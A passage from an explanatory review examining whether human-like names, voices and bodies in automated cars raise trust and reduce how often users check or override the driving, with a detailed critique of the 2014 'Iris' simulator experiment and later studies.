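# Human-like names and voices in self-driving cars, and whether users question the driving

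## Trust, human-likeness and what counts as questioning a car

Automated cars steer, brake and accelerate with varying amounts of human help, and their makers can give them a personal name, a gender or a voice. These features encourage people to attribute human qualities to the car, which psychologists call anthropomorphism. Since at least 2014, researchers have run experiments on whether people trust a human-like car more. Fewer have studied whether the people inside then check, challenge or override its driving less often. This matters for safety because many automated cars still depend on a human supervisor to catch their mistakes.

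Suppose such a car is taking one person down a two-way street and stops behind a stationary van. The van may be queuing for traffic lights, in which case the car is right to wait. But the van's driver may have left to deliver a parcel, and then the car could sit there for ten minutes or pull out into the oncoming lane at a bad moment. The person inside has to decide whether the stop was correct and whether to do anything about it.

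### Who has to watch the road

The level of automation determines how much of that decision is the person's job. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive everywhere in all conditions).

At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving. That person must supervise constantly and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education campaign's chart of the SAE levels. A Level 2 driver who does nothing when the car stops behind the van has therefore in effect approved the stop.

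At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives and monitors the road in set conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the person must take over when the car prompts them to. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, describes a slightly wider duty, in which the person also stands by for a system failure. If a Level 3 car stops behind the van without prompting the person to take over, they have no duty to assess the stop, though they can still reach the wheel and pedals.

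A Level 4 car needs no human driver inside its service area. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the American road-safety regulator, describes this as "system drives, you ride". A driverless taxi may have no steering wheel or pedals, in which case the passenger cannot override the driving by hand. The user of a Level 4 system may still ask it to disengage or to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

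*Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". By that test, spending ten seconds on a phone behind the van is a lapse at Level 2, acceptable at Level 3 until the car alerts the driver to take over, and harmless in a Level 4 taxi. A finding about how often people question a car at one level therefore needs some argument before anyone applies it to another level.

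### Trust, perceived competence and reliance

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition researchers still use. The person in the car behind the van is uncertain because they cannot see past it, and vulnerable because a wrong move into the oncoming lane could injure them.

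Lee and See treat trust as one step in a sequence that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived competence is a belief about how well the car can drive, and trust is an attitude that draws on that belief. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the car in control.

Lee and See describe three grounds for trust in automation: performance (how competent it is), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A passenger might think the car steers well and still distrust it, for example because they suspect the operator tuned it to save time at the expense of caution.

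Reliance can also differ from trust, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what people do. A driver who is late for work may take over from a car they trust, and an exhausted driver may leave control with a car they don't trust. Self-confidence also matters. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among people in a familiar city, where they were sure of themselves, than among people in an unfamiliar one. They also cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which some people's questionnaire answers marked them as prone to complacency, roughly a general readiness to trust automation. In one condition, these people detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for the other participants.

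Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and trust calibration means matching trust to the system's abilities. High trust can be correct, as when a person trusts a car to handle stationary vans and the car handles them well.

### Seeing a mind in the car

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, define anthropomorphism as the tendency to attribute human characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents. With a car, the most important attribution is a mind that notices what is on the road and thinks about it. A name or a voice is only a human-like cue, a design feature that invites this response but won't produce it in everyone.

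Their theory explains this variation with three factors:

- Elicited agent knowledge. People know more about humans than about anything else, and they apply that knowledge when an object resembles a human. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, eyes or a voice can be enough to set this off.
- Effectance motivation. This is the wish to deal effectively with one's surroundings, which Waytz, in the chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, breaks down into control, predictability and understanding. A car that stops for no visible reason would give a person cause to look for an explanation, and "it's being careful" is an easy one.
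- Sociality motivation. People who lack a sense of connection to other humans are more likely to find company in a machine.

Lee and See saw a difficulty in extending the idea of trust between people to machines, because trust in a person depends heavily on that person's intentions and a machine has none. However, people may attribute intentions to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. They also warned that people may miscategorize a machine because of its manners, and so form a distorted idea of what it can do.

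### Complacency and automation bias

Drivers can also stop checking a car that has no name and never speaks. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the task requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Suppose a Level 2 car has stopped correctly behind every van for a month, and its driver has started answering messages in traffic. When the car then fails to slow down, the driver looks up too late.

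Automation bias means relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. For example, an alert driver might steer around a van without looking along the oncoming lane because the car's display shows it as empty, when a cyclist is approaching.

Researchers disagree about how sharply complacency differs from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of experiments that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and automation bias behind both wrong actions and missed ones. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, sorted cases by the machine's error, with incorrect advice triggering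 automation bias and missing advice exposing complacency. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, noted the dispute and used the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is worth keeping for cars because the remedies differ. A camera that prompts drivers to look up could help someone who is answering messages, but would do little for someone who is already looking at the car's display.

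### How to measure questioning

Most studies of human-like cars measured trust, usually by questionnaire. Questioning is harder to record, and every available measure leaves something out.

Eye-tracking cameras can count a driver's glances at the road but cannot show how the driver interprets the scene, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Using gaze as a measure also risks circular reasoning. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car agent should speak, cites earlier work that used gaze to measure trust in automation. If researchers treat a lack of glances as a sign of trust, they cannot also use it as evidence that trust reduced checking.

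Hand position is easier to record, and carmakers already do so. Of the five Level 2 systems in a 2019 IIHS survey, four warned the driver when they detected no hands on the wheel, while Cadillac's Super Cruise used a camera to follow the driver's gaze. Hands on the wheel show at best that the driver could steer soon, not where the driver is looking. In a car designed for hands-free driving, taking both hands off the wheel isn't a sign of neglect.

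Takeover time is how long a driver takes to resume control after the car requests it. It suits Level 3, where responding to these requests is the driver's main duty. But the request itself alerts the driver, so the measure doesn't capture doubts the driver would have had unprompted. Drivers can also take over quickly but clumsily. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) cites work on takeover time and a separate 2024 study of how long driving takes to stabilise afterwards.

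Voluntary overrides, where the driver brakes or steers without any prompt, come closest to questioning as most people understand it. They are informative only if the car sometimes drives in a way the driver might object to, since drivers will rarely override a car that drives well. Some overrides come from impatience rather than doubt. Drivers may also fail to override because they are confused, not because they trust the car. In another study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, and most of them struggled to understand what was happening when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead because it was still out of range.

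A person can also question the car by asking for reasons, such as "Why have we stopped?" In a taxi without pedals, this is one of the few ways left to challenge the driving. Counting these questions misses people who doubt the driving silently and includes people who are merely curious. It also requires a car with an agent that can answer.

The last measure is blame. Researchers stage an accident and then ask participants how far the car was responsible. There is reason to expect human-likeness to affect their answers, since *Social Cognition Unbound* links seeing an agent as human-like to holding it accountable for its actions. But low blame doesn't necessarily mean that participants would have accepted the driving, since they might well have taken the wheel before the crash if they could.

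Researchers can ask people whether they would check, as Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) did in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*. They showed 1,485 American adults a simulated chatbot's answers, either as text or as text with a synthetic voice reading it aloud. After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and said separately whether they would validate it with another source. The voice raised the accuracy ratings. That finding concerns perceived competence in a chatbot, but studies of cars would also need to ask the two questions separately. Even then, people who say they would check may not do so.

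### Three things called naming

Designers can give the car a personal name, as Waytz, Heafner and Epley did in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014) with a car they called Iris. The car can also address its user by name ("Good morning, Anna"), which suggests that it recognises a particular person, even if it has no name itself. Manufacturers can also claim a capability in a driving system's product name, as with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

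Personal names and product names affect users differently, if they affect them at all. A personal name invites people to imagine a mind, and any belief about driving skill has to follow from that. A product name is itself a claim about skill and need not suggest a person. Being greeted by name might make a driver feel known without changing their view of the car's braking. An experiment on the name "Iris" is therefore weak evidence about the name "Autopilot", and vice versa. Personal names have the further complication that they may belong to a talking assistant that does none of the driving.

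### The inference in four links

The worry about human-like cars is a chain of reasoning, and each link needs its own evidence.

1. Human-like cues raise perceived competence. A named, speaking car seems to have a mind, and a mind can notice things and plan. Waytz and his co-authors made this connection themselves: in the words quoted in APS's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*, people should trust technology to work "competently" the more it seems to have human-like mental capacities. To test the link, a researcher would vary the cue, keep the driving identical, and compare ratings of driving skill. The choice of scale matters. The human-likeness questionnaire that Cohn and colleagues used has an item running from "incompetent" to "competent", so a higher score on it can partly be a higher rating of competence under another name.

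2. Perceived competence raises trust. This follows from performance as a ground for trust in Lee and See's account, since people tend to trust automation that reliably achieves their goals. A friendly voice could also raise trust by suggesting goodwill, with no change in how well people think the car drives. A rise in trust alone cannot show which of these happened.

3. Trust reduces questioning. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, and that their trust may then keep growing despite occasional faults. The person who has stopped looking does not see the faults that would have lowered it. Testing this link takes a record of behaviour, such as glances or overrides, from the same people whose trust the researcher has measured.

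4. Less questioning lets more errors through. For this to hold, the car must sometimes be wrong, the person must be able to see that it is wrong, and there must be time and some means to act. A Level 2 driver behind the van has a brake pedal and a view of the road. A passenger in a taxi without pedals may see the same oncoming car and have only a request to make.

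## The 2014 experiment with a car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested whether human-like cues make a car seem to have more of a mind, and whether people then trust it more to drive competently. One hundred people, 52 of them women, with an average age of 26, used a driving simulator. The results cover perceived competence, trust and blame. The researchers did not measure whether people questioned the driving, but they did record something close to it, the time people spent looking away.

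### Three cars, two drives and a crash

Waytz and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three cars. Participants drove the normal car themselves. The plain automated car controlled its own steering and speed after the participant pressed buttons on the steering wheel. The third car drove the same way but also had the name Iris, a female gender and a recorded voice.

Chicago Booth gives two examples of Iris's lines. In one, Iris greeted the participant, gave its name and said it was the car's automated system. In the other, it said that another car had moved into "our lane" and that it would slow down. Heather Caruso, a colleague of Epley's, provided the voice. The recordings played at fixed points on the course, so Iris could not answer participants.

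People with an automated car first practised on a short course. Everyone then drove two courses of about six minutes each and filled in a questionnaire between them. At the end of the second course, another vehicle pulled out quickly and struck the right side of the participant's car. The other driver was always clearly at fault. The researchers had designed the crash to be unavoidable so that everyone would have the same experience, and only one person, in the normal car, escaped it. The journal paper places the crash on a rural highway, while Waytz's account for Slate (2014) describes the other car backing out of a driveway on a residential course, but the other driver caused the crash in both accounts.

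The researchers took these measures:

- Perceived mind. Participants rated how smart the car was, and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route.
- Self-reported trust. Eight questions covered matters such as how safe participants would feel if they owned the car, how far they would trust it in heavy and light traffic, and how willing they were to give up control to it.
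- Liking. Four questions covered enjoyment, comfort and the wish to own such a car.
- Heart rate. The researchers compared the twenty seconds after the crash with a 45-second baseline taken just after the practice course.
- Startle. Forty-two students watched videos of the participants, each student seeing about half of them, and rated how startled each person looked.
- Blame. After the crash, participants rated how far the car and its makers were responsible and how much punishment they deserved.
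- Distraction. From the videos, the researchers worked out how long each person looked away from the simulator during the second drive.

The researchers also treated heart rate and startle as measures of trust, reasoning that someone who trusts the car will stay calmer in an alarming situation. They reversed the two measures so that calmer reactions scored higher, then averaged them into a "behavioural" trust score. They also averaged all ten trust measures, the eight answers and the two reactions to the crash, into an overall trust score.

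### The results

Perceived mind is on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers standardised the trust, liking and blame scores, so zero is roughly the average of all participants and positive scores are above average. The last column compares Iris with the plain automated car, which isolates the effect of the human-like cues.

| Measure | Normal car | Plain automated car | Iris | p, Iris against plain automated |
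|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | .002 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 | .02 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | .14 |
| Behavioural trust (heart rate and startle) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | .001 |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 | .55 |
| Blame | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | .03 |
| Times looking away | 0.16 | 2.07 | 2.13 | not significant |
| Share of time looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% | not significant |

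Iris seemed to people to have more of a mind than the plain automated car, and their overall trust in it was higher by a reported 0.48 standard deviations (d = 0.48), close to the 0.5 that is by convention a medium effect. But when people said how much they trusted the car, the difference between the two cars was not statistically significant (p = .14). A gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven if Iris had no effect.

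Automation raised self-reported trust more than Iris did. Trust rose by 0.78 from the normal car to the plain automated car, and by a further 0.23 with Iris.

### What carried the trust score

The means in the table suggest that heart rate and startle, two of the ten measures, account for roughly half of the difference in overall trust between the two automated cars. The other eight measures, which are answers to questions, make up eight-tenths of the score and differed by 0.23, which contributes 0.18. Heart rate and startle make up the other two-tenths and differed by 0.74, which contributes 0.15. The total of 0.33 matches the published difference of 0.32 apart from rounding. Without heart rate and startle, the difference was not significant.

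That would matter less if heart rate and startle were solid measures of trust, but they correlated at only .28, sharing about 8% of their variance. The standard formula for combining two measures gives their average a reliability of about .44, compared with .91 for the eight answers. An unreliable measure usually makes a real effect harder to detect, so the low reliability doesn't account for the difference between the cars. But it's unclear what the two reactions had in common, and whether that was trust.

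Self-reported trust and reactions to the crash also differed across the three cars in dissimilar ways, which is another reason to doubt that both reflected trust. Automation raised self-reported trust a great deal but left reactions to the crash no calmer than in the normal car. Iris calmed the reactions but had no clear effect on self-reported trust. The timing may explain some of this, since participants answered the trust questions before the crash.

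People may also have been calmer with Iris for reasons unrelated to its driving. Chicago Booth describes the voice as soothing, and a soothing voice might relax someone who has no opinion about the car's braking. The researchers also measured baseline heart rate before either of the main drives, so someone who was tense throughout the second drive would show a large rise even if the crash itself had little effect. Epley wrote in Wired's *Sorry, Rover -- man's best friend may be his GPS* (2014) that people had lower heart rates while behind Iris's wheel. That would fit a generally more relaxing drive, but the journal paper reports only the change measured after the crash.

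### How much a hundred people could show

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Waytz and colleagues do not give the size of each group, but a hundred people in three conditions means about 33 per car. For two groups of n people each, the expected test statistic is d × √(n/2). With d = 0.48 and n = 33, this is about 1.95, just below the usual significance threshold of about 1.99. So if 0.48 were the true effect, an exact repeat of the experiment would have about a 49% chance of detecting it.

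The published d may be slightly too low. It matches the formula 2t/√df, which here gives 2 × 2.34/√97 = 0.48, but that formula suits an experiment with two equal groups, and this one had three. The usual calculation for two groups of 33 gives a d of about 0.57, which raises the power to about 64%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which would have required about 70 people per car if the true effect were 0.48.

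These figures are based on the observed effect, which may differ from the true one. When power is low, an effect usually has to look large to reach significance, so significant results from small experiments tend to be overestimates. Still, the size of the Iris effect isn't suspicious in itself. *Talking body*, a study of human-like voices and bodies, cites a meta-analysis of 78 experiments with robots in which human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect on trust.

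The experiment had too little power for the self-report result (p = .14) to establish that Iris left people's stated trust unchanged. If Iris had truly raised stated trust by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would have missed the effect about three times in four.

### Perceived mind or perceived competence

The paper's explanation is that Iris seemed to have a mind, and that an agent with a mind seems better able to control what it does. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, supported this. Perceived mind statistically accounted for part of the relationship between the type of car and overall trust, with a 95% confidence interval from .31 to .55.

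Participants who said that the car was smart, sensed its surroundings, anticipated events and could plan a route were describing a car that drives well, so it would be odd for them not to trust it in traffic. The paper defines a mind as a capacity for rational thought and conscious feeling, but none of the four questions is clearly about consciousness. Even "feel what was happening around it" could refer to sensors. The analysis may therefore show mainly that people who think a car is competent also trust it.

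Iris's script makes this more likely. In *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley told Nesterak that the team had written the voice instructions to suggest that the car had a mind, including foresight about the road ahead. A participant who hears Iris announce that another car has turned into the lane has some evidence that Iris noticed it, and could rate Iris highly for anticipation without thinking of it as a person.

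The researchers also made the effect of the human-like cues harder to isolate by scoring the normal car as 0, the plain automated car as 1 and Iris as 2, and analysing all three together. About two-thirds of the rise in both perceived mind and overall trust came from the step between the normal car and the plain automated one, neither of which had a name or a recorded voice. Much of the mediation result could therefore arise simply because a car that can drive itself seems smarter than one that can't. Analysing only the two automated cars would have tested the human-like cues better.

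One result does support the paper's interpretation. Iris scored well above the plain automated car on perceived mind but only slightly, and not significantly, above it on liking. If participants had rated Iris higher on everything just because they found it charming, liking should have risen too. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that the cues together made the car seem more capable, whether or not anyone imagined a mind inside it.

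### One voice in the car and another in the room

In the plain automated car, the experimenter read from a script that described the car's features, suggested when to use them and explained what was about to happen. Chicago Booth incorrectly describes this car as silent. Iris's recordings followed the same script, with changes where necessary.

This was a sensible precaution, because if only Iris had explained the drive, any extra trust might have come from the information. But it meant the experiment compared the car's recorded voice with a researcher's live voice. Some people may have felt watched when an experimenter talked to them, which could have raised their heart rates. Others may have found a real person's explanations reassuring, which would have raised trust in the plain car and made Iris look less effective. Readers cannot tell from the results which of these effects, if any,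 occurred.

The results can't show which cue mattered, either. Waytz says in *Cars Are Social Actors* (Jaffe, 2014) that "all we did was give it a voice, a name, and a gender", but Iris also introduced itself, said "I" and spoke of "our lane". Every participant who got one of these cues got all of them. The voice might have caused the whole effect and the name none of it, or the voice might have worked only because it spoke in the first person. A carmaker that gives its car a name but no speech can learn little from this experiment. Because the researchers used only one name and one speaker, some of the effect may also be specific to Caruso's voice.

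### Why people blamed Iris less

Participants rated how responsible they themselves, the car, its designers and its manufacturer were for the crash. They then imagined the same accident on a real road with a different driver, and rated how strongly they felt that the driver deserved to be jailed, the car to be destroyed, and the engineer and the company to be punished. The blame score combines the six ratings of the car and its makers.

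People blamed the plain automated car most, Iris less and the ordinary car least. Two opposing influences could explain why Iris fell in the middle. Automation increases blame because a car that steers itself can be responsible for an accident in a way that an ordinary car cannot. But if the car also seems competent, people more readily accept that the other driver caused the crash. The paper compares this to a crash in which another vehicle hits a trusted, competent driver.

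They note that their explanation depends on the other driver being clearly at fault. They couldn't stage a crash that was the same for every participant and clearly the fault of the participant or their car, so they couldn't test how Iris would affect blame in that case. They predicted that people would have given Iris more of the credit if the car had avoided the accident. An obvious mistake might disappoint people more in a car that seems competent than in a plain one, and later experiments on driving errors address this possibility.

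Only two of the six ratings were about the car itself. The other four were about the people who designed it and the company that developed it. Since all six were closely related (their internal consistency was .90), the lower score for Iris probably includes lower blame for its makers. We can infer little from that about how closely people would supervise the car.

Researchers have since applied the naming method to other moral questions. *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, for example, used a driving system called "Alina" to study how people judge a car that must sacrifice either its occupant or pedestrians.

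### Nothing to question

Participants had little reason to check or override the car. In Wired, Epley describes the course as uneventful until the crash, which participants could have done almost nothing to prevent. Nothing on the course resembled the stop behind the van.

Participants also had few ways to question the car that would have shown up in the data. Iris's voice was a set of recordings, so it could not answer if they asked for a reason. They could turn on the automated features with buttons, but Waytz and colleagues do not report how often anyone turned them off or reached for the brake. The closest measure of reliance was a question about willingness to give up control, but it measured an attitude, and participants answered it before anything had gone wrong.

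In a six-minute drive, looking away 2.8% of the time amounts to about ten seconds, and the 2.7% for Iris is less than half a second shorter. The paper calls this a floor effect, meaning that the scores were too close to zero to tell the conditions apart.

The measure had room to show people looking away more, which is the worry about human-like cars, because a floor effect normally hides decreases, not increases. But people were on a short drive in an unfamiliar simulator with electrodes attached to them, so they had little time to get bored and good reason to pay attention. The published table also gives no standard deviations for these figures, so readers can't work out how large a difference the experiment could have missed. The near-identical averages are therefore weak evidence either way.

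The only clear difference in how much participants looked away was between the normal car, at 0.1%, and the two automated cars. People looked away more when they no longer had to steer, whether or not the car had a name. Looking away for ten seconds suggests complacency only if participants were responsible for supervising the automated cars, and Waytz and colleagues do not say whether they were.

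The purpose of the research helps explain why the experiment shows so little about whether users question the driving. General Motors funded it with a grant, alongside the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Epley told Nesterak that the carmakers' main challenge was getting people to use self-driving technology, more than designing it, and that they wanted to know whether people would trust such vehicles. For that purpose, more trust is a success. The funding is no reason to disbelieve the numbers, but a team concerned about overtrust would probably have built some mistakes into the car's driving and counted who noticed.

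### Retellings and replications

Many accounts of the experiment make the trust result sound firmer than it was. In their discussion, Waytz and colleagues write that people with Iris "reported trusting their vehicle even more" than people in the plain automated car, although the p-value for that comparison was .14. APS also wrote in its summary that participants reported more trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, cites the experiment simply as finding greater trust.

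Other accounts are more careful. Jaffe compares the self-reports for Iris with those for the normal car, and that difference was large and significant. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* describes the finding as higher "physiological trust", which is closer to how the two automated cars differed.

The blame result has also been misreported. Chicago Booth reports that people blamed Iris considerably less than participants who drove themselves blamed their cars, but the table shows that they blamed Iris more. Iris received less blame only when compared with the plain automated car.

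Searches of the web, PubMed and preprint servers found no direct replication. This gap matters because the result has a p-value of .02 and roughly even odds of repeating. *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier study by Epley and others, and did not find enough evidence that lonely people anthropomorphise objects more. That shows why replication is worthwhile, but it concerns a different claim and doesn't count directly against the Iris result.

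*Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, by Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, is the closest later test. Participants watched online videos of a fully self-driving car that overtakes a stopped bus and hits a pedestrian. The car was silent, spoke about itself in the third person, or introduced itself and spoke in the first person, and half of the versions included a small humanoid robot. Among 147 participants, of a planned 300, neither the way the car spoke nor the robot significantly affected trust. Competence ratings were highest for the first-person voice, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = .057).

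This study is only weak evidence against the Iris result. Its data were incomplete, its participants watched a video instead of sitting in a simulator, and they rated their trust after seeing the car injure someone, whereas participants in the Iris experiment rated theirs before any crash.

The wider research is mixed. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) summarises studies in which human-like agents in cars inspired trust and made the car seem more intelligent. But Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley found, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, that simple cues do not always make an automated agent seem human. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, people who saw a human-looking avatar rated the system as no more human-like than did people who saw an image without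 human features. Iris did seem more mindful than the plain car, so something in its mixture of name, voice and script had an effect that a picture alone may not have.

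## Experiments that separate the name, the voice and the face

Iris had a name, a gender and a voice, so Waytz and colleagues could not tell which of them raised trust. Other researchers have varied human-like cues one or two at a time. Several used a factorial design, in which they tested versions of the car with both of two features, with each feature alone, and with neither. Most of their results concern trust or perceived competence. The few on behaviour come mostly from drives in which people had no automation to supervise.

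### A car that uses its driver's name

The experiment in *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* (2025) tested four versions of an automated car's agent with 84 participants. The agent called drivers by name, expressed emotions, did both or did neither. The researchers expected each feature to raise trust and acceptance on its own, but expected the two together to do harm.

Cars that both used the person's name and expressed emotion did worse on some measures than cars that did only one. People whose car did both were less likely to show "behavioral trust" than those whose car only expressed emotion, and less inclined to use the car than those whose car only used their name. They also found the car less useful than people in either single-feature group did.

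These comparisons show the effect of adding a second feature to the first. They don't show that either feature alone is better than having neither, so a carmaker can't conclude from them that greeting drivers by name raises trust. Each group also had only about 21 people, which gives a comparison between two groups roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That may be why the combination appeared to do worse on only some measures.

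The name in this experiment was the user's, not the car's. Searches found no experiment that varied only the car's name. The closest is the online study by Wallbridge and colleagues, but the version of the car that named itself also spoke in the first person. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the name "Iris".

Results for agents that express emotion are also mixed. In *Enhancing Driver Experience in SAE Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, Zeng, Alam and Bazilinskyy gave a robot-like agent gestures, facial expressions and emotional feedback. The emotional feedback had no significant effect on acceptance or overall workload.

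### The uncanny valley of mind

The original uncanny valley is about appearance. People like robots more as they look more human, until the robots look almost but not quite human, and then people like them less. The uncanny valley of mind applies the same idea to apparent thoughts and feelings. On this view, a machine that seems to feel things can unsettle people even if it looks like an ordinary dashboard.

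Psychologists often divide a mind into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Most of the questions about Iris's mind were closer to agency, such as whether the car could anticipate events. In the 2025 experiment, people attributed more experience to the car that used their name and expressed emotion than to the cars with only one of these features. The two findings are compatible, because a car that seems to plan ahead sounds like a better driver, whereas apparent feelings don't reassure people about its driving and might make it seem moody.

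The results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. A car that keeps using someone's name while telling them how it feels may simply be annoying or sound insincere. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure unease and show that it accounts for the loss of trust. They would also need to test several levels of apparent mind, because two levels of each feature aren't enough to show a valley-shaped curve.

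The wider literature doesn't settle the matter. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of research on the uncanny valley and trust, found inconsistent definitions and measures and proposed criteria for better experiments. "Uncanny valley of mind" is a reasonable label for how those 84 people reacted, but it hasn't yet been shown to explain why they reacted that way.

### Adding a voice

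In *Increasing anthropomorphism and trust in automated driving functions by adding speech output*, Forster, Naujoks and Neukum (2017) added a voice to an existing interface. As the title indicates, speech made the automated functions seem more human-like and raised trust. In a related experiment with 17 people, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues (2017) compared a warning tone with added speech and recorded reaction times and ratings.

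A chime signals that something is happening, but a voice saying "Waiting for the van ahead" also explains what. If drivers trust the car more with the voice than with the chime, the reason could be the voice's human sound or the added information. If it is the information, a line of text might have worked as well.

Comparing whole interfaces has the same problem on a larger scale. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Intelligent User Interfaces That Mimic Human Behavior* (Ruijten, Terken and Chandramouli, 2018) compared a conversational interface with a graphical one. Average trust was 4.46 for the conversational interface and 3.70 for the graphical one, a gap of just over half a standard deviation. The conversational interface also scored higher on perceived intelligence, likability and human-likeness, by between about half and two-thirds of a standard deviation. Since all the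 ratings rose together, it's hard to say whether people trusted the interface because it seemed human or just preferred it overall.

In Cohn and colleagues' chatbot study, everyone read the same answers and only some people also heard them, so the voice added no information. The system introduced its answers as either what "I found" or what "the system found". This pronoun change was varied separately from the voice, whereas Iris combined the two. The voice raised ratings of both human-likeness and accuracy in all four generations studied. This is fairly good evidence that a voice alone can make a system seem more competent, though the answers were about recipes and medicines, not driving.

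How a car speaks can matter too. *Polite speech strategies and their impact on drivers’ trust in autonomous vehicles* reports two experiments in which cars asked for help, gave reasons or thanked the driver. People rated polite cars as more sociable and trustworthy, and found their instructions more acceptable. Unlike thanks, a reason is again partly information. *Talking body* cites an experiment that is more worrying for supervision, in which a "smiling voice" raised trust in an agent and sustained it despite evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. If a voice did the same in a car, a driver might keep trusting the car after seeing it brake late.

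The effect of voice gender is harder to judge. In *Female Voice Agents in Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Only More Likeable*, Dong, Lawson and colleagues put twenty students through simulated rides in a Level 5 car. Each student heard a male and a female synthetic voice, with and without a small humanoid robot beside the seat. The students rated the female voice as more competent, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale (p = .025), and the male voice as safer. They described the female voice as "friendly" and "trustworthy" but artificial, and the male voice as "confident" but aggressive.

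Both results are open to doubt. The researchers tested nine scales, and a standard correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about .006. The competence result doesn't meet that threshold. The safety result does, but its published figures contain an error. On the five-point scale the paper describes, an average of 4.85 allows a standard deviation of at most about 0.8, and the table gives 0.99. The study also used only one voice of each gender, so the students may have been comparing two particular voices rather than male and female voices in general. They were also rating the agent, which talked while the car drove, so even a solid difference in competence ratings would not necessarily mean that they thought the car drove better or worse.

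Almost all of these experiments used scripted voices or a hidden human operator. Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) note in *ChatGPT on the Road* that pre-scripted prompts and limited voice commands have kept drivers from talking naturally with in-vehicle agents. They tried an agent based on ChatGPT. The ability to answer unexpected questions is itself a human-like cue, so the older results may understate the effect a voice can have now.

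### Adding a face or a body

*Driving With Agents* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of the in-car experiments on appearance, with 116 licensed drivers whose average age was 23. The agent was either a head or a full figure with arms and legs, shown on a tablet screen or built as a physical object on the dashboard. All four versions had the same female voice and facial expressions. Participants drove a simulator themselves for about ten minutes and asked the agent to find music, change the route and send a message. An experimenter secretly controlled the agent's replies.

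Neither the fuller body nor the physical presence significantly affected trust by itself, but the combination mattered, as these averages on seven-point scales show. Cognitive trust is how credible, accurate and trustworthy people found the system, and affective trust is how positive, enjoyable and likable.

| Agent | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Perceived control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, on screen | 6.10 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
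| Head, on dashboard | 6.31 | 6.19 | 5.89 |
| Full figure, on screen | 6.38 | 6.14 | 6.13 |
| Full figure, on dashboard | 5.90 | 5.74 | 5.50 |

People trusted the full figure less, and felt less in control, when it was on the dashboard than when it was on the screen. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a physical figure with a body feels like another person who wants to take over the driving. A mediation analysis supported the role of perceived control. But people felt about equally in control with the full figure on the dashboard (5.50) and with the head on the screen (5.52), the least person-like of the four combinations. If a sense of "another person" threatens control, the head on the screen should have scored clearly higher.

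People who knew little about in-car information systems had more cognitive trust in the full figure than in the head, but people who knew a lot did not. That would fit the idea that people attribute human qualities to things they don't understand in order to explain them. However, because of how the researchers coded their regression, this gain applies to agents on the screen, and their coefficients imply no gain for figures on the dashboard.

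The trust in question was in a system for music and navigation. Nothing in the experiment drove the car, so it can't show whether a body makes people trust automated driving. Other researchers have tested that more directly:

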